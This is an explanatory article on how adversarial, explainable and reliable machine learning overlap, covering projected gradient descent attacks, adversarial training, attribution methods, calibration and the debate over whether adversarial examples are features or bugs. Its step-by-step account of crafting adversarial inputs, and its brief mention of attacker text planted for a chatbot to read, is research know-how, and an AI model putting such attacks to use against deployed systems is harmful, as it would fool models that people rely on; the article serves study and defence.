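# How adversarial, explainable and reliable machine learning overlap

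## Three fields and the terms they share

Adversarial, explainable and reliable machine learning are three fields of research on models that learn from data, such as image classifiers, credit-scoring systems and chatbots. Such a model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the model's outputs match known answers on a collection of examples, and developers then measure its accuracy on other examples that they held back. A good score on that test doesn't answer the questions these fields study. Researchers in adversarial machine learning study how someone could deliberately make a model fail. Those in explainable machine learning study why a model gave a particular output. Those in reliable machine learning study whether a model will keep working in real use, and whether anyone can tell when it has stopped.

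Of the three fields, only adversarial machine learning has clear boundaries. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life cycle at which they occur. An attacker may corrupt the training data, extract private information from a trained model, or alter an input when the model is used. The taxonomy excludes inaccuracy that no attacker caused.

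"Reliable" machine learning is a loose term that here covers accuracy under distribution shift (a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use), calibration (agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right), and abstaining when an answer is likely to be wrong. As an example of shift, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, describe a model that is trained on photographs of traffic signs taken where it rarely snows and then has to recognize the same signs in a blizzard. They use "robustness" for resistance to both this kind of shift and deliberate attacks. Adversarial robustness is a narrower term for how well a model's answers stay correct under the worst change an attacker is allowed to make.

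*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) opens with compact definitions that are an excellent starting point for reading across all three fields. Cresswell argues that researchers tend to improve one or two properties of trustworthy AI at a time and overlook the effect on the rest.

### Attacks, and training against them

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that a model errs, although the right answer has not changed. The threat model defines "slightly" by stating what the attacker knows and may change. A "white-box" attacker has the model's parameters, while a "black-box" attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. In image research, the attacker may usually change every pixel by at most some amount ε. If x is the original image and δ the change, then no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤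 ε, and the images within reach form a small box around x known as an ε-ball. A threat model for a chatbot might instead allow any text that an attacker can plant on a web page the chatbot will read, in which case there is no obvious ε.

Once the permission is fixed, the attack is an optimisation problem. Training works by lowering a number called the loss, L(θ, x, y), which is large when a model with parameters θ gives a low probability to the right answer y. The attacker holds θ fixed and pushes the same number up:

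maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The standard search method is projected gradient descent, which in this use climbs, despite its name. It runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point inside the ε-ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, that is, how fast the loss would rise with each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters here, not its size.
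4. If a pixel has strayed further than ε from its original value, put it back at the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising or the budget of steps runs out.

In symbols, each round computes xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))), where Π projects the result back into the ball. The earlier "fast gradient sign method", from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step of the full size ε. Many small steps lead to inputs with higher loss than one large step does, because the gradient changes along the way.

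Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson. The trainer looks for the parameters that do best against the strongest attack on them, averaged over the data:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice, each training round uses projected gradient descent to attack a batch of examples under the current parameters, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked examples. Because this changes the model, the next round needs new attacks. Training therefore takes several times as much computation.

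*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) is the paper to read first on this, especially its second section, which sets out the min-max problem. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, attacks could change brightness by up to 8 levels out of 255. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. A network of the same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered images, so adversarial training lowered that accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. Later networks have improved on both of the robust network's figures, but the practice of reporting the two accuracies side by side dates from this period.

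A figure like 45.8% is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under attack. A small true inner maximum would guarantee that no permitted change can fool the model, but projected gradient descent finds only a candidate for that maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence is decent, but some defences work mainly by spoiling the gradients that the attack relies on. A fair test therefore uses an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence.

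### Ways of explaining a prediction

The most common explanations are feature attributions, which score how much each part of the input influenced one prediction. A saliency map shows these scores laid over an image.

The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the rate at which a model's score changes with each part of the input. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) began with a linear score, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function can approximate it near any one image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient, which can be shown as a map of pixel importance. They also interpreted the bright pixels in this map as those that need to change least to affect the score most, which is information an attacker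 can use to choose which pixels to change.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the model's internals. It first cuts the input into recognisable parts, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It then makes thousands of variants by randomly deleting words or greying out patches, runs the model on each one, and gives more weight to variants closer to the original input. Finally, it fits a linear model with only a few non-zero coefficients to these results, and those coefficients are the explanation. Using more coefficients would match the original model more closely but make the explanation harder to understand. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified the random sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanations.

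SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payout among players. It starts from the model's average output, when no feature of the case is known, then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. The size of a change may depend on which features were revealed earlier, so SHAP averages over every possible order. By construction, the attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that within a broad class of additive explanations, which includes LIME's, only this rule satisfies three reasonable-sounding conditions. One is that a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Exact attributions are hard to compute. Thirty features already have over a billion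 subsets, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard. Practical versions take samples and often assume that features vary independently, which means running the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that they would have received it with an income of £45,000. Wachter and colleagues also note that counterfactual explanations resemble adversarial examples in form.

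All of these methods relate inputs to outputs. Another line of work studies features, the patterns that a network's intermediate layers compute. Single neurons are poor units for this analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as directions that are not at right angles. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network used to separate these concepts. It takes the activations of one layer (the numbers the layer produces for a given input), converts them into a much longer list of numbers, and rebuilds the original activations from that list. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises non-zero entries, so nearly the whole list is zero for any one input. Researchers then collect the inputs that make a given entry non-zero and try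 to name what they share. They can also raise or lower the entry by hand and check whether the model's output changes accordingly. This is the better test, because a name that fits the examples may still not describe what the entry does.

### Faithful, stable, or merely good-looking

People mean at least three different things when they call an explanation good. One is faithfulness, meaning how accurately the explanation describes what the model used. This is hard to measure because, for most models, nobody knows the right answer to compare it with. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore tested their method, LIME, on simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten features for any review. LIME recovered over 90% of those features. It is unclear whether success on models simple enough to check carries over to models too complex to check, and this concern applies to much of the field.

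Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input or the output hardly changes. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes how an attacker can exploit unstable explanations by changing the input slightly, so that the prediction stays the same but the explanation changes beyond recognition. The survey is also the best source for a notation that covers both attacks and explanations. A stable explanation is not necessarily faithful to the model, since a method that produced the same picture for every input would be perfectly stable but useless. And where a model's behaviour changes abruptly between neighbouring inputs, a faithful explanation has to change too.

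A saliency map that neatly outlines a dog is more persuasive than a scatter of dots, whether or not the model used the outline. Baniecki and Biecek point to randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues, which showed that judging maps by eye can favour methods that merely appeal to people. A useful explanation may well expose a flaw in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of them trusted the classifier. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, three did, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

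### Confidence and when to abstain

A classifier normally attaches a probability, its confidence, to its answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), the paper to start with on this subject, defines a classifier as calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, the share of correct answers among predictions made with confidence p is p. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. To measure how far a classifier falls short, Guo and colleagues sort its predictions into bins by confidence and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

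Calibration alone does not make a model useful. If 30% of patients have a disease, a model that outputs 0.3 for every patient is perfectly calibrated but does not help a doctor tell which patients have it. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point in general form. Calibration does give a model a sound basis for abstaining. Guo and colleagues describe a diagnostic network that passes a case to a human doctor when its confidence is low, which works only if low confidence means the network is more likely to be wrong. Conformal prediction instead outputs a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, provided new data resemble the data used to calibrate it.

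In 2017, Guo and colleagues were surprised to find that newer, more accurate image networks were worse calibrated than an old, small one, and were nearly always overconfident. Language models have the same problem. When *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs, none was well calibrated at all confidence levels. At their highest confidence level, GPT-5.2 was off by only 0.008 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.05, so the answers they were most confident in could largely be trusted. Other models were off by 0.7 or more at some confidence levels. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "calibration" more broadly, including, for instance, when outputs are less varied than the range of valid answers. The narrower sense, how well confidence matches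 correctness, is what matters for deciding when to abstain.

### One small classifier in all three fields

A model with three inputs can show how the fields overlap. Its score is f(x) = w·x with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), and a positive score means "yes". For the input x = (1, 1, 1), the score is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the answer is "yes".

The attributions are 2, −1 and 0.5, so the first feature counts strongly toward yes, the second counts against it, and the third counts weakly toward it. The input gradient is w itself. LIME recovers the same three numbers if it fits the raw score and treats a deleted feature as zero. If it fits the probability, as in the original paper, it returns different coefficients. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, discusses the tradeoffs between these choices. SHAP's value for a feature of a linear model is the feature's weight times its difference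 from its average, so SHAP also agrees if the average input is zero. If the average input were (1, 1, 1), SHAP would give every feature an attribution of 0, because this input would be exactly average. Even for a model that anyone can read at a glance, then, the explanation depends on what the input is compared with.

Suppose an attacker can change each feature by at most ε and wants the model to answer no. The best move lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative one, so δ = −ε·sign(w) = (−ε, +ε, −ε). The score falls by ε(2 + 1 + 0.5) = 3.5ε and reaches zero at ε = 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. Projected gradient descent can't improve on this, because the gradient of the score is the same everywhere. Only one of the eight ways to move all three features up or down by 0.43 flips the answer, so choosing the directions at random would usually fail.

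An attacker can move a linear model's score further when the model has more inputs. If each of n features can change by up to ε and the weights have average size m, the score can move by up to εmn, so many invisible changes can add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% after a change of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also printed the pattern of weight signs used in the attack, which has no visible connection to 3s or 7s. The weights fully describe this model and still look like noise, so a saliency map that looks like noise may also be accurate.

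Reliability cannot be judged from w alone. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) turns the score of 1.5 into a confidence of 0.82, but to check that confidence, the user has to collect many cases with confidence 0.82 and see whether about 82% of the answers are right. Suppose that only 68% are. Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which divides every score by one constant chosen on held-out data. Dividing by 2 gives a score of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.68. This improves reliability, but the answer is still yes, the attributions keep their proportions, and the attack still succeeds at ε ≈ 0.43.

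Explanation and attack are closer, since the weights w of a linear classifier both explain its output and determine how to attack it. In a deep network the gradient takes the place of w, but it changes from point to point. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that this hardly mattered, and that networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear classifiers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on piecewise linear networks. An image and its adversarial version typically lay on different linear pieces, and the direction of attack crossed more boundaries between pieces than a random direction did. The gradient at x is therefore useful for starting an attack, but it is a doubtful explanation of what the network does once the attack has succeeded. Researchers disagree about how closely explanation and attack still match in deep networks.

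There are five competing views of how these fields overlap. The first is that robust and interpretable models use the same features. The second is that packing many concepts into few dimensions makes models both fragile and opaque. The third is that explanations and adversarial examples are answers to the same question. The fourth is that explanations are themselves targets of attack, and the fifth is that reliability requires more than resistance to attackers. The evidence on these views concerns whether robust models have more accurate explanations or only cleaner ones, whether understanding a model helps to defend it, and whether one system can be robust, explainable and reliable at once.

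## The view that robust and interpretable models use the same features

Training optimizes an image classifier only for predicting the correct label. The network will therefore use any feature that helps it tell cats from dogs, whether that is ears and tails or a faint texture that people can't see. Suppose that many such textures predict the label well, and that a tiny change to the image can reverse them. A network that relied on them would be easy to attack, and an accurate explanation of its predictions would consist of patterns that mean nothing to people. The same textures would make the network both fragile and hard to understand, so a network that didn't use them would be more robust and easier to interpret.

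*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for this view. Its definitions in Section 2 and experiments in Section 3 make it the paper to read first.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues start with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. How furry an image looks could be a feature, and so could a weighted sum of pixels whose weights look like static. Writing E for the average over the data, they define:

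- f is ρ-useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero. On average it points to the right class.
- f is γ-robustly useful if E[min over permitted δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero. On average it still points to the right class after the worst change that the threat model allows.
- f is a useful, non-robust feature if its ρ is clearly above zero but it fails the robust test for every γ ≥ 0. An attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

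In ordinary training, a model can lower its loss by using any useful feature, robust or not. Adversarial training computes the loss after the attack, when relying on a non-robust feature raises the loss.

These definitions involve human perception only through the threat model, because researchers choose permitted changes that a person would not notice. Like human vision, a robust feature is therefore largely unaffected by those changes. People may still not recognise the feature, so the claim that robust features are also interpretable needs separate evidence.

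### Two experiments on training data

Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained a network against perturbations of Euclidean length at most 0.5 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), then used it to rebuild every training image.

1. Run x through the robust network and record the activations of the last layer before the output.
2. Pick another training image at random as a starting point.
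3. Alter the starting image by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same activations as x.
4. Store the result with the label of x.

The new image contains whatever the robust network detects in x. Everything else comes from the random starting image and has no relation to the label. They trained a new network on this "robust dataset" in the ordinary way, without attacks. For comparison, they built a "non-robust dataset" following the same steps with an ordinary network. The accuracies on the real CIFAR-10 test images were as follows.

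| Training | No attack | Attack with ε = 0.25 | Attack with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on CIFAR-10 | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on CIFAR-10 | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on the non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%, still far below the 82% that adversarial training achieved.

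In the other, more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each training image, altered the image imperceptibly until an ordinary network put it in that class, and labeled it as that class. A person would see clear photographs with wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

With wrong labels chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a harsher version, the label always moved to the next class in the list, so every bird was labelled "cat" and every cat "deer". A network that learned from what people can see in those images would call real cats deer and score close to zero, but the new network scored 43.7%. On nine broad animal classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it scored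 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted labels.

The adversarial changes must contain patterns that also occur in unaltered images and correlate with their classes, because meaningless changes could not have taught a network to recognise real photographs. If different networks learn the same non-robust features, this would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with shifted labels and found that the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

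### Why robustness can cost accuracy

If non-robust features are useful, a model that gives them up should lose accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) calculated this loss for a simple kind of data in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

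With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations. A classifier that uses only this average is right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 shifts each weak feature by 0.06 against the label. The average of the weak features moves to −0.03y, and the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature, which is +1 or −1, hardly changes.

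A cleverer classifier doesn't escape. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier has ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ on these data, its accuracy under this attack is at most δ·p/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 and an ordinary accuracy of 99%, the limit is 19%, and the reasoning is short. After the attack, the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite class. So in 95% of attacked cases the strong feature is right and the weak ones are misleading, and nothing distinguishes such a case from an ordinary one in which the weak features are right and the strong one is wrong. Those ordinary cases make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% accuracy can afford to get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it has to follow the weak features in the other four fifths. Under attack it will do the same, and it will be right in at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19%. (Spending its permitted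 errors on other cases would help it less.)

They also proved that, if ε is below 1, adversarial training makes a linear classifier use only the strong feature and reach 95% accuracy with or without an attack. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) has since proved a similar result for a small convolutional network, where ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust feature and adversarial training suppresses it.

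It is less clear how far this trade-off between robustness and accuracy applies to photographs. Tsipras and colleagues built their data so that no classifier could be both robust and very accurate, but people recognise most photographs and aren't fooled by small pixel changes. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar data on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier does exist, but ordinary training still fails to find it. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy on handwritten digits when there were few training examples.

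Ilyas and colleagues used another simple model to show why robustness might help explanation. Two classes form two clouds of points with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier takes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so its input gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ. Suppose that μ = (1, 0.2) and that the two coordinates vary independently, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The gradient then points along (1, 20). The classifier relies almost wholly on the second coordinate, where the classes barely differ, because that coordinate varies so little that even a small difference is informative. It is also the easiest coordinate to attack. Adversarial training in effect makes the variances larger and more alike. With the attack-strength parameter λ in their formula set to 1, the gradient becomes roughly (0.38, 0.18), and its angle to the line between the two class means falls from 76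 degrees to 14. The robust classifier's gradient is therefore much closer to the real difference between the classes.

### What robust networks represent

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) studied the activations of a network's penultimate layer, which they call the network's representation of an image. They took two unrelated photographs and altered one until its representation matched that of the other, the target. With an ordinary network, the altered photograph looked nearly the same as before. With an adversarially trained network, it came to resemble the target. This resemblance appeared with different starting images, and also with targets from classes absent from the network's training data.

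They then limited how much the starting photograph could change. A small change was enough to bring the ordinary network's representation close to the target, but the robust network's representation could come close only when the limit was much larger than the changes used in its training. Robustness to small changes therefore seems to have also affected how the network responds to much larger ones.

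Engstrom and colleagues also picked individual numbers in the representation and searched for images that maximised each one. This produced uninterpretable patterns for ordinary networks but recognisable things such as stripes for robust ones. For a given number in a robust network, the same concept appeared from different starting images and in the test photographs that activated the number most strongly. Stopping the search early added stripes to a photograph and left the rest intact.

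Most of this evidence consists of pictures that readers judge by eye, which is a weak test of an explanation. Its important strength is that Engstrom and colleagues produced their pictures without adding a preference for natural-looking images to the search. Earlier methods added one to get attractive pictures out of ordinary networks, which made it hard to know how much of the picture came from the network. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way of putting a human prior into the network itself, since it penalises reliance on anything that an unnoticeable change can reverse.

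### Casper's four links

In 2023, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper used findings like these to argue that the study of interpretability and the study of adversarial examples are "inseparable". He described four links between them.

1. More interpretable networks tend to be more robust, and more robust networks tend to be more interpretable. Training for readable gradients, for example, can also make a network harder to attack.
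2. Interpretability tools can guide the design of attacks. This also tests the tools, because somebody who really understands a network should be able to exploit it.
3. Adversarial examples are themselves a means of interpretation, especially when a person can describe the change that fooled the network.
4. Both fields offer ways to look for hidden misbehaviour. A model may behave well on every input its developers try and badly on rare ones, and methods that examine or attack its internal activations don't depend on stumbling on the right input.

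Only the correlation between robustness and interpretability bears directly on whether the two have a common cause. Researchers could use attacks to test interpretability tools and learn how a network works even if fragility and opacity were unrelated. Casper's thesis about the two fields is therefore safer than the claim that robust and interpretable models use the same features, and he did not treat the correlation as decisive.

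### Features or bugs

A rival explanation is that adversarial examples are bugs, faults of a particular network that have nothing to do with the patterns in real images. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that such bugs exist. Its attack pushes an image towards a wrong class for one network while pushing it towards the right class for ten other networks of the same design, so that the change fools only the chosen network. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time against that network and 0.8% of the time against a newly trained one. The standard attack succeeded 99.6% and 52.1% of the time, respectively.

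Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on standard adversarial examples classified 23.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 2.5% for a network trained on his examples, so the second network had learned nothing about real photographs from these changes.

He also built a task that has no non-robust features in any intuitive sense. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. When a deep network was trained until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 per pixel could make it misclassify almost all test images. When training stopped early, the network was robust. The fragility here comes from overfitting to the wrong labels.

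Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), which is the best place to follow the dispute. They said they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from features, so networks would still be vulnerable even if every bug were fixed. They added that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer and that networks learn nothing useful from them, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared features. Their reply is fair, but it means giving up the simplest form of the view, in which fragility has a single cause.

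*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) raises another objection, which concerns the random labels. An attack towards "cat" may add a faint trace of something robust and visibly cat-like, and a network could learn from that trace because the original content of the images is unrelated to their random labels. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of these images and got 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than twice the rate of guessing. This is only a lower bound on the leakage. With the shifted labels, the same test gave 6.81%, below guessing, because the visible content is consistently paired with the wrong label. The 43.7% accuracy from shifted labels is therefore much better evidence for the view than the 63.3% from random labels, although it is lower.

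Eric Wallace suggested instead that the new network might be copying the old one, whose judgements determined the labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the result also holds between networks of different designs, so the new network must be copying features rather than particular weights. Copying useful features would confirm their hypothesis.

The definitions are a weaker point. One example in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) adds a useful robust feature to a useless fragile one, and the sum formally counts as useful and non-robust. Nakkiran goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because under it every dataset has non-robust features. Ilyas et al. concede that their theory doesn't capture the idea exactly and rest their case on the experiment. With shifted labels, an attack on Goh's combined feature would flip only its useless part, and a network trained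 on the result would not generalise to real images.

Casper asked how well each of seven pieces of evidence could fit the view that adversarial examples are bugs. Several of his answers involve regularisation, a general pressure on a network towards simpler functions.

| Evidence | How it might fit with bugs | Casper's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and interpretability tend to improve together | Regularisation could produce both | Inconclusive |
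| Adversarial examples transfer between networks | Networks trained on one task may acquire the same faults | Inconclusive |
| Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy | Regularisation can also do this | Inconclusive |
| Networks learn from images labelled with the attacker's target | Poorly, since leakage explains little of it | Strong evidence for features |
| Nakkiran's examples don't transfer or teach | Well, since they are bugs | Both exist, but bugs take a special search, which somewhat favours features |
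| Networks that pack in more features are easier to attack | Well, but deep, narrow networks have proved more robust than shallow, wide ones | Moderate evidence for features |
| An approximation for very wide networks finds useful, unreadable features in the data | Real networks may not use them | Weak evidence for features |

He concluded that the truth is between the two views but closer to the one based on features. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the experiment with the attacker's labels. His conclusion about packing is the most doubtful, because it assumes that narrow networks have more superposition than wide ones.

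### Whether the features are real

A pattern that predicts labels can still be a poor guide to the world. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether non-robust features are real aspects of things that people don't perceive, perhaps because they can't take in patterns that span a whole image. Li, Wang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that they are not. Their test of whether a feature is real is whether it is also useful to networks that learn in other ways. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using Ilyas and colleagues' method, then trained networks on them with labels and with three methods that don't use labels: matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise.

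For each method, Li and colleagues divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy from the original images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between learning methods, but well between network designs trained the same way. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to learning from labels.

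This narrows the claim more than it refutes it. In the non-robust dataset, only imperceptible patterns correlate with the labels, and a method that never sees labels is unlikely to pick those patterns out from the visible content. Its failure doesn't show that the patterns are absent from real photographs, and the shifted-label result is strong evidence that they are present. The failure does suggest that a network's alien features depend on how it learned as well as on the data.

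Li and colleagues' finding about the robust dataset counts more heavily against this view. Under a stronger set of attacks, which changed each pixel by up to 4/255, a network trained on that dataset with labels was only 12.37% accurate. With one of the label-free methods, accuracy fell to 0.23%. They infer that robust features in the data are not enough to make a network robust.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

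*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to settling the dispute, by measuring how common each kind of example is. Crawford and colleagues attacked a network, then measured how much each successful example changed the outputs of four other networks trained from different random starts. They counted an example as a bug if the change was less than a tenth of the typical difference between real images of the two classes. On CIFAR-10, about 40% of successful attacks with changes of up to 3/255 were bugs. At 8/255, the usual limit in research on this dataset, only 0.2% were, so attacks of that size almost always change features.

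Training can also reduce one of the two weaknesses without reducing the other. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly, cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from about 40% to 16%. It did not make the features harder to change, as the average Euclidean distance needed to change them was 0.38 with or without it. Adversarial training protected against both weaknesses, and the average distance for an adversarially trained network was 1.61.

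Crawford and colleagues also offer an answer to Li. They trained a network on a robust dataset and found 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, against 61.6% for adversarial training. If robust features gave no protection against bugs, most successful attacks on this network should have been bugs, but fewer than 10% were. The network had relearned non-robust features from images that were supposed to lack them. They explain this by proposing that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, which ordinary training can pick out again. This explanation preserves the idea that features cause fragility, and it also means that cleaning the data can't replace constraining the network.

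Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. On tissue images, a network trained only on the attacker's labels reached 59% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Because the labels were random, some of that accuracy may come from leakage, as in Goh's objection. Their comparison with adversarial training doesn't have this problem. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary tissue images from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised it from 24.89% to 45.78% on copies with blur, noise and similar damage. The gain on damaged retinal scans was larger, from 27.72% to 60.90%, and only the chest X-rays for pneumonia showed no gain. Mouton and colleagues used small images and artificial damage, so scans from another hospital might give a different result. Still, the features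 that made these networks easy to attack also seem to have made them unreliable.

Non-robust features may mislead a network even on clean photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary and a robust network on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of them, and the robust network alone on 4.3%. When they filtered out fine detail, the ordinary network got 31.8% of the photographs in this second group right. Some of this recovery may be chance, since any two networks disagree on borderline images, and a small change to such an image can switch a network's answer between right and wrong. Consistent with this explanation, cropping the edges by 2% removed about a third of the photographs from the group, but others replaced them and its size barely changed.

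Zhang and colleagues ran a further test that is harder to dismiss. They moved the fine detail of a misleading photograph onto another photograph, and the model gave the same wrong answer in just 0.17% of cases. Detail that misleads a model in one image therefore rarely does so in another. This doesn't contradict the definition of a feature used by Ilyas and colleagues, which allows a feature to depend on the whole image, but it makes such features even harder to describe.

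Other recent work looks for the cause of adversarial examples inside the network. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) summarises an account by Allen-Zhu and Li in which each neuron learns a robust feature plus small amounts of many others, and an attack pushes along the sum of these small amounts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition instead. The accounts may be compatible, since *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarially trained networks drop non-robust features and so have less superposition.

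### What this means for explanation

The network trained on shifted labels often classifies an ordinary photograph of a cat as "cat", although every training image that looked like a cat was labelled "deer". A saliency map that outlined the cat's ears would look convincing but would be wrong about why the network produced that label, because a faithful map would show a pattern that no one can recognise.

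Ordinary networks use visible features too, so their case is less extreme. But Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, nobody should expect explanations of it to be both faithful and meaningful to people. They criticize methods that make explanations smoother or more natural-looking after training, because these can hide features the model uses.

People may still be able to describe a feature they cannot read. Zhang and colleagues were able to say that certain errors depend on fine detail and its exact position in the image, which is informative even though no one can recognize the detail as an object. Casper allows that people may one day fully explain such networks, though not through concepts they grasp intuitively. Such explanations would suit an engineer looking for faults better than a patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis.

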